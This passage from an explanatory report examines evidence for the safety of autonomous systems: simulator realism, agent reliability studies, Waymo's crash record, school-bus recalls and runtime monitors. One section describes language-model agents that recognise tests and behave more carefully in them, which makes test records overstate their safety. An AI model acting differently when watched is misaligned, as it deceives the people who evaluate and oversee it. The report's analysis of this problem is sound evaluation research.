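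Testing then moved to two physical tracks, a 4-kilometre highway and an urban one. A real car drove on them among virtual vehicles, and a traffic simulator adjusted those vehicles' movements to the car's. This augmented-reality method lets a real car go through many dangerous encounters without hurting anyone. It tests the car's brakes, steering and planning on a real road surface, but it can't show whether the cameras and lidar would have detected the other vehicles, because those vehicles were simulated. In the small-car experiment, the lidar system's hidden failures came from perception.

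Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the expected result is the same as in their simulation of natural traffic. They built that simulation from recorded driving and assume that results in it represent safety in the real world. For that to be true, the recordings must give the right frequency for rare manoeuvres, as with any importance sampling. People must also drive around an autonomous car much as they drive around one another. If they follow it more closely or cut in front of it because they expect it to yield, the estimate will be precise but will describe traffic that differs from what the car meets on the road.

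### Learned simulators and realism scores

Engineers used to build virtual roads largely by hand. In a learned simulator, a neural network trained on recordings generates what a self-driving car's sensors would register. Waymo announced one in 2026, called the Waymo World Model. It is adapted from Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive scenes. Waymo's model produces matching camera images and lidar readings. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other road users, or send the car down a route it didn't take in the recording. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant in the road.

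Simulation widens the range of test cases well beyond what a fleet has recorded, which helps find failures. It is harder to know whether the car would behave the same way in reality. Waymo shows that its simulated scenes look convincing but gives no figures for how often its car's simulated behaviour matches its real behaviour. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their review that even a simulator that matches recordings perfectly may be wrong once the car leaves the recorded path. For a tornado, there may be no recording to compare the simulation with.

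Waabi publishes an average realism score of 99.7% for its simulator, Waabi World. To calculate the score, Waabi recreates a real truck's drive in the simulator, runs the same software there and measures how far the two paths differ. Waabi's chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, told Tech Brew (2025) that a match across very many situations would prove "there's no difference between the real world and simulation". Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* reports the company's claim that it can now prove its trucks safe in simulation without running them for miles on real roads.

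Comparing the truck's behaviour is a better test than comparing images, because it shows how any flaws in the images affect the driving. But the score is an average, so it can hide a few large differences. If Waabi compared 1,000 pairs of drives, the score would be 99.7% if every pair differed by 0.3%, but also if 997 pairs agreed perfectly and three had nothing in common. Those three might be the only drives in which the truck had to brake hard. The acceptable difference also depends on the situation, since thirty centimetres hardly matters in an empty lane but can decide whether a truck hits a cyclist.

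Matched pairs are also scarcest for rare events, because each pair needs a real drive. A developer could rerun its recorded near misses in the simulator and count how many turn out the same way. If it had 30 near misses and all of them matched, the 3/n rule would still allow disagreement in up to 10% of similar events. A realism score from ordinary driving therefore supports claims about ordinary driving, but it does little to show that a real truck would have avoided a crash that the simulated truck avoided.

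### Running the same task again

Physics is less of a problem in tests of software agents, because a test environment can use the same kinds of tools and files as the real one. But the results are still unstable, because an agent may succeed at a task once and fail at the same task the next time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this for 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web research and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, in which the agent deals with simulated airline customers.

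Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers calculated consistency as

C = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five attempts have the same outcome, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if the split is three to two. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2. An agent that always fails scores 1, so the measure only makes sense alongside accuracy.

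The researchers measured robustness by changing something that should not matter and dividing the new accuracy by the original, capping the result at 1. They had another model reword each task in five ways, renamed and reformatted the tools' inputs and outputs, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. An agent that solves 60% of the original tasks and 48% of the reworded ones scores 0.8. The ratio can miss changes in which tasks an agent solves, because an agent that fails ten tasks it had solved and solves ten it had failed still scores 1.

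Consistency was low for every model, including the newest. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when a request was reworded, and the size of the drop varied widely between models. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to do a task and so vary more between attempts.

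When an agent performs inconsistently, passing a test once is weak evidence that it will pass again. An agent with an 80% chance of success at each attempt has only a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row. Running each task once may give the right average success rate, but it can't show which tasks the agent completes reliably. That matters most when nobody checks the agent's work before it takes effect, for instance when the agent issues refunds.

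Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare but serious violations. Newer models broke the rules of the airline tasks much less often, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Another language model judged what counted as a violation, so these figures include its mistakes. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26. On the full set, agents appeared less accurate and more overconfident than they were, because the answer key marked some correct work as wrong.

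### Agents that recognise a test

A policy can behave differently in a test without having any concept of a test. The camera-based model car drove differently in simulation simply because the images were different. A language model might also behave differently because it recognises the test. Developers and outside researchers have found that some current models can often tell when they are being tested, and that some mention it in their written reasoning. The clues may be an invented company name, an unusually tidy set of files or a temptation that looks staged.

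If an agent is more careful when it recognises a test, its record in testing is better than its record in use will be. Suppose that an agent recognises a share r of the tests and never fails those, and that it fails a share u of all other tasks. The failure rate in testing is then

(1 − r) × u

Suppose an agent recognises 80% of test runs as tests and never fails in those, but fails in one in 1,000 of the runs it does not recognise. Testers will see one failure in 5,000 runs, while users who give the agent similar work will see one in 1,000. A clean test record is also weaker evidence. If the agent recognised 80% of 3,000 clean runs, only the other 600 show how it behaves in use, and the 3/n upper limit on its failure rate there rises from one in 1,000 to one in 200. If it recognised all 3,000, more runs of the same kind would not help.

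Testers rarely know r. The agent's written reasoning gives only a rough estimate, because a model can react to a clue that it is being tested without mentioning it. Recognition is also harmless if it doesn't change what the agent does. Testers can check this by running the same tasks with and without the obvious clues. If the agent fails more often without them, the original passes overstated its safety. If the failure rate stays the same, that is reassuring only about the clues the testers removed. Developers can also compare the failure rate in tests with the rate that log review finds in real use.

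## Safety records of deployed systems

Outsiders can rarely compare test results with performance in real use, because few companies publish both a system's failures and how much people use it. Waymo, the main exception, releases its driverless mileage and a list of crashes, and has described how it trains and checks its driving software.

### How Waymo trains and checks its driver

Waymo builds its software from one large neural network, the Waymo Foundation Model. As Waymo describes it, one part of the network combines camera, lidar and radar readings so the car can react quickly. Another part uses camera images to interpret unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an open lane. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car. Engineers adapt this network into three large models: a driver, a simulator and a critic. They then train a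 smaller version of each, because the originals are too big to run in a car or to simulate and evaluate hundreds of millions of miles.

Waymo trains its driving software by reinforcement learning in a simulator, and also on events from real trips. A critic model flags poor driving in the logs of driverless trips, and Waymo generates better responses to the same events and trains the software on them. Waymo then tests the new version in the simulator, where the critic checks whether the fix worked, and releases it only after a safety review.

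A runtime monitor in Waymo's cars checks every path the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls this monitor a "hard backstop" against paths that break a limit or risk a collision. It is separate from the driving software but also uses machine learning.

Because the driver, simulator and critic come from one model, they may share blind spots. If the model tended to mistake a child on a low tricycle for street furniture, the driver would not slow down, the simulator would rarely produce a tricycle that rolls into the road, and the critic would flag nothing in the logs. The validation layer might miss the child too. Its physical limits don't depend on the model, but a collision check requires the child's position, and the decoder that proposes paths also produces signals for validating them. Waymo acknowledges that without a robust critic, the driver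 risks "grading its own homework", but it has not shown how often such shared errors occur.

Some of Waymo's checks rely less on the model. Passengers and residents report bad driving, collisions leave physical evidence, and engineers test the cars on closed courses and public roads. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it approves a new version. One compares the car's collision avoidance with that of a reference model, such as a model of an unimpaired, attentive human driver. Others cover cybersecurity, traffic law, predicted crash rates and behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo can limit the weather, locations and total mileage for which it approves a version, and can suspend the service if problems appear.

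Outsiders cannot tell how strict this process is. Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets and describe the final weighing of the criteria as qualitative. In *Written Testimony* to the US Senate, Peña (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, says that three Waymo executives, including Peña, make the decision. Waymo (2025) reports that the certification company TÜV SÜD audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance. The auditors reviewed documents, interviewed staff and watched operations. They confirmed that the processes followed industry standards but did not measure how well the cars drive.

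### An independent count of crashes

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in four urban areas from 2021 to 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). The comparison excluded freeways, which driverless Waymo cars did not use at the time.

The difficulty was in deciding what counted as a crash. Companies had to report any physical contact, whereas human drivers leave more than half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore cleaned the companies' reports in four steps:

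1. They merged duplicates, which reduced 1,692 reports to 977 incidents.
2. They removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads, were not really crashes or occurred while a human was driving. Two more had no usable description, which left 736.
3. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. They answered "yes" for 80 and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups.
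4. Of these 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo cars, and 64 of those cars had no human driver.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in 49.957 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's was 68% lower. At the human rate, the cars would have had about 203 crashes.

The human rate comes from about 900,000 crash involvements, so nearly all the statistical uncertainty lies in the 64. The ratio of the two rates is 0.315, and its 95% confidence interval is approximately

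0.315 × e^(±1.96/√64) = 0.25 to 0.40

If chance were the only source of error, Waymo's crash rate would be 60% to 75% lower than the human rate. The intervals for single cities are much wider. Those in the table are based on the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference | 95% interval |
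|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% | −84% to −66% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% | −58% to −4% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% | −89% to −37% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% | −87% to +274% |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | −75% to −60% |

The Austin result, which IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) rounds to 4%, is almost no evidence about safety there, because it compares only two Waymo crashes with the 1.9 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The combined result barely changes when the human rates are weighted by Waymo's mileage in each city. Waymo drove a third of its miles in San Francisco, where the human rate is lowest, so the weighting lowers the expected number of crashes from 203 to 192, which makes the reduction 67%.

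The result depends more on which incidents the researchers judged worth reporting than on chance. Of the 64 crashes, 39 were "maybe" cases, and without them Waymo's rate would be 88% lower than the human rate. Including all 372 driverless Waymo incidents would make it 83% higher, but that would compare light scrapes with crashes that people reported to the police. The difference would disappear if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents they left out.

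Teoh and colleagues checked their judgement by looking for signs of police involvement in the reports. They found them in 16% of the incidents they had discarded, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the "yes" cases. These percentages imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 incidents, slightly more than the 159 they kept, although they conclude that their count is conservative. Raising Waymo's count in the same proportion would reduce the 68% reduction to about 64%.

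The types of crash also favour Waymo. Its cars were the main cause, or possibly the main cause, of only ten of the 64 crashes. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, though the uncertainty interval for that figure just includes no difference. Collisions with cyclists were the one type with a higher rate than for human drivers, by 19%, but Waymo's cars had only three.

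Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, partly because 31 of the 64 cars were empty. Including injuries of unknown severity, Waymo had 21 injury crashes, 75% fewer than human drivers would have had. If the empty cars had been in injury crashes as often as the occupied ones, there would have been about 29 injury crashes, a 66% reduction. Empty cars spare people from injury but add traffic. At these crash rates, robotaxis would increase total crashes only if they drove more than about three miles for every human mile they replaced.

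No one died in the 64 crashes. At the human rate, the cars would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over this distance, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having none.

### Waymo's newer figures

Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* reports that in September 2026 Waymo published results for 271 million driverless miles, up to the end of June. The counts below are calculated from the reductions on Waymo's safety page, which compares its cars with human drivers on the same kinds of road.

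| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | about 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

The 95% interval for the first reduction, which is based on only three serious crashes, runs from about 85% to 99%. Waymo takes crash severity from police reports and marks it as unknown if it has not obtained the report by publication. Some serious crashes may therefore be missing, but even with ten more, the total would be less than a quarter of the number expected from human drivers. The airbag figures help address the problem of empty cars, because Waymo says its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

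The expected numbers depend on Waymo's estimate of how often humans crash, which has a very large effect in San Francisco. Waymo assumes 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles there, while IIHS found 1.27. Part of the difference is that Waymo adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report. Making the same adjustment to the IIHS figure, by dividing it by 0.68, raises it to 1.87. This adjustment nearly closes the gap between the two sources in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's San Francisco figure is still 3.6 times higher.

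Geography probably explains much of the remaining gap. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Dense districts have more crashes. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but it makes the result depend on a model of local risk. Nearly 60% of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo counts as avoided are in San Francisco. If the human rate there were 1.87, the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 71%, which is still large.

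Waymo also combines the results of all its software versions, so a good average could hide a recent decline. Its earlier figures covered 170.7 million miles up to December 2025. Subtracting them from the latest totals leaves about 101 million miles, nearly all from the first half of 2026. Over those miles, injury crashes fell from 0.71 to 0.61 per million miles, while crashes that opened an airbag rose from 0.28 to 0.32. Both changes could be due to chance, so there is no sign that safety has worsened as the fleet has grown.

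### What the critics say

Much of the criticism concerns comparing self-driving cars with an average driver. That average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Teoh and colleagues caution that beating it does not make a car "safe". Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* discusses a stricter standard from Phil Koopman, a researcher on self-driving car safety, who would compare the car with a careful and competent driver. Such a driver slows down near a school before a child appears, so a car that brakes quickly after seeing the child could still fall short. Crash statistics alone cannot show whether a car meets this standard, because nobody records how many miles careful drivers cover.

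A group called Impact NYC claimed that Waymo cars have fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire vehicles but a higher rate of serious ones. Miller (2026) rejects this claim as wrong. Waymo says that no public source gives both crashes and mileage for taxis and ride-hailing cars across a wide range of outcomes. Insurance claims allow a comparison with human-driven cars, though not with taxis specifically. Peña cites an analysis by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of 25 million miles, which estimated 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. In the same research, Waymo gives reductions of 86% and 90% compared with recent human-driven cars, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

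Another objection is that Waymo produces most of the evidence about its own safety. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends the figures, but quotes an interviewee who says they would be "more credible" if they came from somebody else. The IIHS study answers much of this objection, although it also relies on Waymo's own mileage and crash reports.

The figures describe only the conditions in which the cars have driven. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that Waymo's cars stay on urban roads it has already mapped, and Waymo notes that its cities have no appreciable snowfall. Waymo's mix of driving also differs from that of human drivers in the same cities. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, but 41% happened in the dark, compared with 27%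 for humans. Without mileage by speed limit and time of day, nobody can tell how much these differences help or hurt Waymo in the comparison.

The evidence on deaths remains the weakest part of the record. When Waymo was providing about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman objected in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* to the company's message that it was already saving lives, because "nobody knows" how that would turn out. The evidence on injuries has since become strong. But at the human rate in the IIHS data, a fleet would be in only about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, so one or two crashes could change the result considerably.

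### Crashes without mileage

Even a basic crash rate is unavailable for other American robotaxi companies. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but not how far their cars drive. The regulator set up its crash database mainly to spot defects and enforce recalls, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (2026), a presentation by Espeland, who works at NHTSA, states that its crash statistics do not support any safety claims.

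In the IIHS study, researchers used the same rules as for Waymo and counted 41 driverless crashes by Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operation in October 2023. If Cruise had driven 10 million miles, its crash rate would have been close to the human rate. If it had driven 30 million, its rate would have been about a third of the human rate. The crash reports do not include the mileage needed to tell which is correct. Companies with poor records also have a reason not to publish their mileage voluntarily, so the available figures may come from the safer fleets.

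The reports also have gaps. Companies black out part of nearly every description, and sometimes all of it. The database does not distinguish between a remote worker who steers the car and one who only gives it information. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting property damage, which brought it closer to the rules for human drivers and should reduce the number of trivial cases. Teoh and colleagues think their method will become unsustainable as fleets grow, because someone has to read every description. They want companies to report mileage by month, location and type of operation. Waymo supports a similar change, and Peña asked Congress for a national repository of crash and mileage data.

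### Which tool deserves the credit

Waymo's record is good evidence that the whole service crashes less than human drivers in these cities. It doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the critic, the simulated tests or the validation layer. Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar, detailed maps and new brakes. They follow speed limits, avoid the risks of a driver drinking or texting, and can request information from a human assistant in unusual situations. A car with these advantages might have a low crash rate even if one of its testing tools contributed nothing.

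To measure the effect of one tool, a developer would need to compare similar cars with and without it. Because switching off the validation layer on public roads would be dangerous, the developer could instead log every path that the layer blocks and replay each event in a simulator without the block. If the layer intervened 1,000 times and the simulated car crashed in 50 of the replays, the developer would estimate that the layer had prevented 50 crashes, subject to the simulator's accuracy. For a tool used before release, the developer could give two engineering teams the same software and let only one of them use the tool. Waymo describes what the validation layer does but doesn't report how often it intervenes or with what results.

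A low average crash rate also doesn't rule out a defect that every car in the fleet shares, and Waymo has recalled software for such defects.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The benefit of a single monitor is easier to see in the F-16 fighter. The US Air Force began equipping F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014, after developing it with NASA and Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer. The system monitors a human pilot instead of a learned policy. Like the safety system tested on the X-62, it repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery immediately. It then compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

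The system waits until almost the last moment to intervene, because pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch off a monitor that kept interrupting them. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin credited it with saving more than ten pilots. On a training flight over Arizona in 2016, a student lost consciousness during a hard turn, and the aircraft dived towards the ground until the system pulled it out.

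These cases are stronger evidence about the monitor than Waymo's crash rate is about any of its tools. The flight recorder shows where the aircraft was heading, that the pilot did nothing and that the system then acted. An unconscious pilot in a steep dive would have been very unlikely to survive without it. But the count of pilots saved leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent and any harm from unnecessary pull-ups, so it is not a success rate.

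The task also suits a monitor unusually well because the ground doesn't move, an accurate map of it exists, and climbing is nearly always safe. A robotaxi's monitor has to predict what people will do, and braking is not always safe. The F-16's record therefore shows that an automatic fallback can save lives when the danger is easy to predict and a safe way out exists, but developers can't use it to estimate how many robotaxi crashes a monitor will prevent.

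### Cooling plants run by reinforcement learning

By contrast, a learned policy controlled the cooling plants in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022), which reports live experiments by Google and DeepMind with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. At two commercial sites, the policy used about 9% and 13% less energy than the existing rule-based control. It had to stay within limits set for the equipment and the building, and human operators could override it.

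In 2018, DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* described similar protection for Google's own data centres. Every five minutes, the software predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, discarded those in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against the operators' safety limits. The local control system checked the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators could switch from AI control back to the ordinary rules at any time.

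This arrangement meets the last two of the five conditions for preventing harm more easily than a car does. A building warms up over minutes or hours, so an operator usually has time to notice a problem. The fallback is a controller that runs the plant every day. The two checks also use limits that engineers wrote, so they do not share all the learned controller's blind spots.

The experiments measured energy savings, not accidents prevented. Nobody ran the same plant without the limits or the override, so the results do not show how often the learned controller would have damaged equipment or let a building overheat without them. Two sites are also too few to estimate the rate of rare failures. The results do show that a learned policy can be useful in a commercial plant while simpler controls and human operators can still stop it.

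## Investigations and disclosures after failures

Crash statistics show how often a service fails but rarely why. When a failure comes to light, investigators can reconstruct what the car or software agent did and identify which of the five conditions for preventing harm was not met. Some of the most informative failures of 2025 and 2026 injured nobody, so crash counts leave them out.

### School buses in Austin

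Texas and Georgia have similar laws requiring drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing and its hinged stop signs extended. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and along its far side while children were getting off. Investigators at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. In the opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), they reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before.

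The evidence came from Austin, where the school district had cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who pass illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. After the Atlanta case, the district searched its footage for Waymo cars. None of its bus drivers had reported one, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the search found 19 illegal passes between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, notes that most reports came from Austin because it had the cameras, whereas Atlanta's depended on somebody catching a car in the act. Without cameras or a witness, the same violations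 would not have become public.

Waymo's own monitoring had also detected the problem. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Its engineers found the cause in October. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a 20 August software release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road. The existing feature had not caused this before the release, so testing either the feature or the new prediction software alone could easily have missed the fault.

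| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo produces the release with the fault, which most of the fleet receives in mid-September |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring picks up the first known event |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to send out a repair ahead of the normal schedule |
| 5 November | Waymo begins installing the repair and assures the district that updates are in place |
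| 17 November | All affected cars have the repair |
| 20 November | The district, now aware of 19 passes, demands that Waymo stop driving at bus hours |
| 1 December | A Waymo car passes another loading school bus |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars pass two more buses |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a second inquiry, into whether the repair was adequate |

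Waymo's recall came after the repair because carmakers have to report safety defects to NHTSA even when they can fix them over the air. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office wrote to Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving during school bus hours, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on the recall eight days later.

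Five of the 19 passes happened after Waymo's assurance of 5 November. In one, the car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district's lawyers treated the five passes as proof that the update did not work. They are weak evidence of that, because the last took place on 14 November, three days before the update had reached every car, and some or all of the five may have involved cars still running the old software. They do show that Waymo gave its assurance too early.

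The later passes are stronger evidence against the repair. A district official told Fox Business (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*) that the bus in the 1 December case had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the district had issued 25 tickets by early March, six more than the 19 passes it knew of in November.

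Even so, passes became less frequent. Austin recorded 19 before mid-November, about 1.5 a week, and 6 from then until early March, about one every two school weeks. If the true rate had not changed, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The repair, or something else that changed that winter, probably helped, which fits Waymo's claim of "material improvement" to The Independent.

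The passes may have continued partly because the recall addressed only one of several causes. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the earliest from 25 September, so it did not link at least seven of Austin's 19 passes to it. The district's footage also shows passes from the first week of school, before most cars had the faulty release. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 onwards, which also suggests that the behaviour began before the release.

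Koopman argues that either explanation reflects badly on Waymo's testing. If the behaviour was old, the company had either missed it or left it unfixed. If a software update introduced it, earlier versions' safe miles did not predict how the new version would behave around school buses. From the record, both explanations appear partly true.

### One answer from a remote assistant

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading students on a five-lane road in Austin. Three cars then passed the bus in another lane. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". Another car passed before the assistant answered "No", and the Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, so six vehicles passed the bus in all. Nobody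 was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents but does not regulate, describes the events in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

Here the fourth condition held, because the car recognised a possible danger in time, stopped and asked for help. The fifth failed, because the human response cancelled a safe fallback already in effect. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) attributes the incident to human error in its headline, but investigators have confirmed only that the answer was wrong and have not yet determined the probable cause. The system's design matters too, because a single mistaken word was enough to send the car past flashing lights and extended stop arms that its own sensors could have checked. Research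 on supervisors' attention could help explain why a remote worker might give a wrong answer.

The autumn failures were of a different kind. Testing before the August release missed the fault. Waymo reports "successful validation" of the repair, but the passes continued after the repair was installed, so that result did not fully carry over to real bus stops. Waymo's log review found an early case, but the company did not begin installing the repair until 44 days after that case.

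During that time and afterwards, Waymo kept its cars on the road during school bus hours. The district had asked it to stop from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m., but Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. Koopman lists milder measures, such as putting a safety driver in each car or using bus-tracking apps to keep away from stops. A reader of Koopman's article objected that cars which prevent many deaths overall may be worth having even if they do worse in a few rare situations. That is a good argument for running a robotaxi service, but a weaker one against pausing it for about eight hours on school days. A pause would also have made some trips less safe by moving them to human drivers, who crash more often, but the passengers who benefited from Waymo's trips were different people from the children who bore the extra risk at bus stops.

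It is still uncertain whether Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers around school buses. Austin's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by human drivers. That is about 194 a week over a 36-week school year, so Waymo's 1.5 a week came to about 0.8% of the total. Its cars did worse than human drivers if they made up less than 0.8% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Koopman's rough estimate is that they were perhaps ten times worse. Waymo told Axios that its repaired software performed better than human drivers (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The missing figure is how many times each car has encountered a stopped school bus, which investigators requested in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

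On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened its inquiry into the repair and announced that most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and was still open at the start of December. NHTSA did not say how many incidents it had identified. If its count includes all 19 of Austin's early passes, at least 20 incidents must have happened after the repair, far more than the six extra tickets Austin had issued by March. Most of the later incidents would then come from other cities or from Waymo's own records.

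Most of the incidents happened after the repair, but the rate per mile could still have fallen a long way. The period after the repair is much longer than the weeks in which the faulty release was in use, and the fleet drove nearly twice as many miles a week in the first half of 2026 as in October 2025. The repair did not remove the behaviour, however, since incidents continued. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holiday and citations depend on somebody recording the violation.

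### Flood water and closed freeways

Two later recalls concern failures that Waymo reported itself. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles that might do the same. The car's perception worked, but the fifth condition failed because the car should have stopped.

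On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. Such restrictions are quick to apply and don't require the car to behave differently, but they depend on Waymo predicting where water will collect. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have been present through most of the mileage behind Waymo's good crash record. That would not be surprising if the cars had rarely met deep water on a fast road.

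The other recall followed two sets of freeway incidents. As Waymo recounts in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given its cars better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Some had failed to recognise the zone or had prioritised avoiding another hazard. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported the recall by 19 June.

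The second condition failed between April and May. The first remedy mainly addressed closures that Waymo could learn of in advance, and it did not stop cars from entering a zone they had to recognise from the cones. The software Waymo installed in June is meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards and slow the car when it may already be in one. Waymo also gave remote assistants more scope to help a car that has entered a zone.

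Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, as the clusters of five and seven cars did, so a fleet's miles are not fully independent trials. If one Waymo car misreads a closure sign, the others may well misread it too. We could infer much less about other drivers from one human's mistake. But because Waymo controls its fleet centrally, it could restrict every car within about a day of the May events.

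### The Cruise crash

A fallback response can itself cause harm. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but struck her, and she ended up underneath it. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over. As the car did so, it dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

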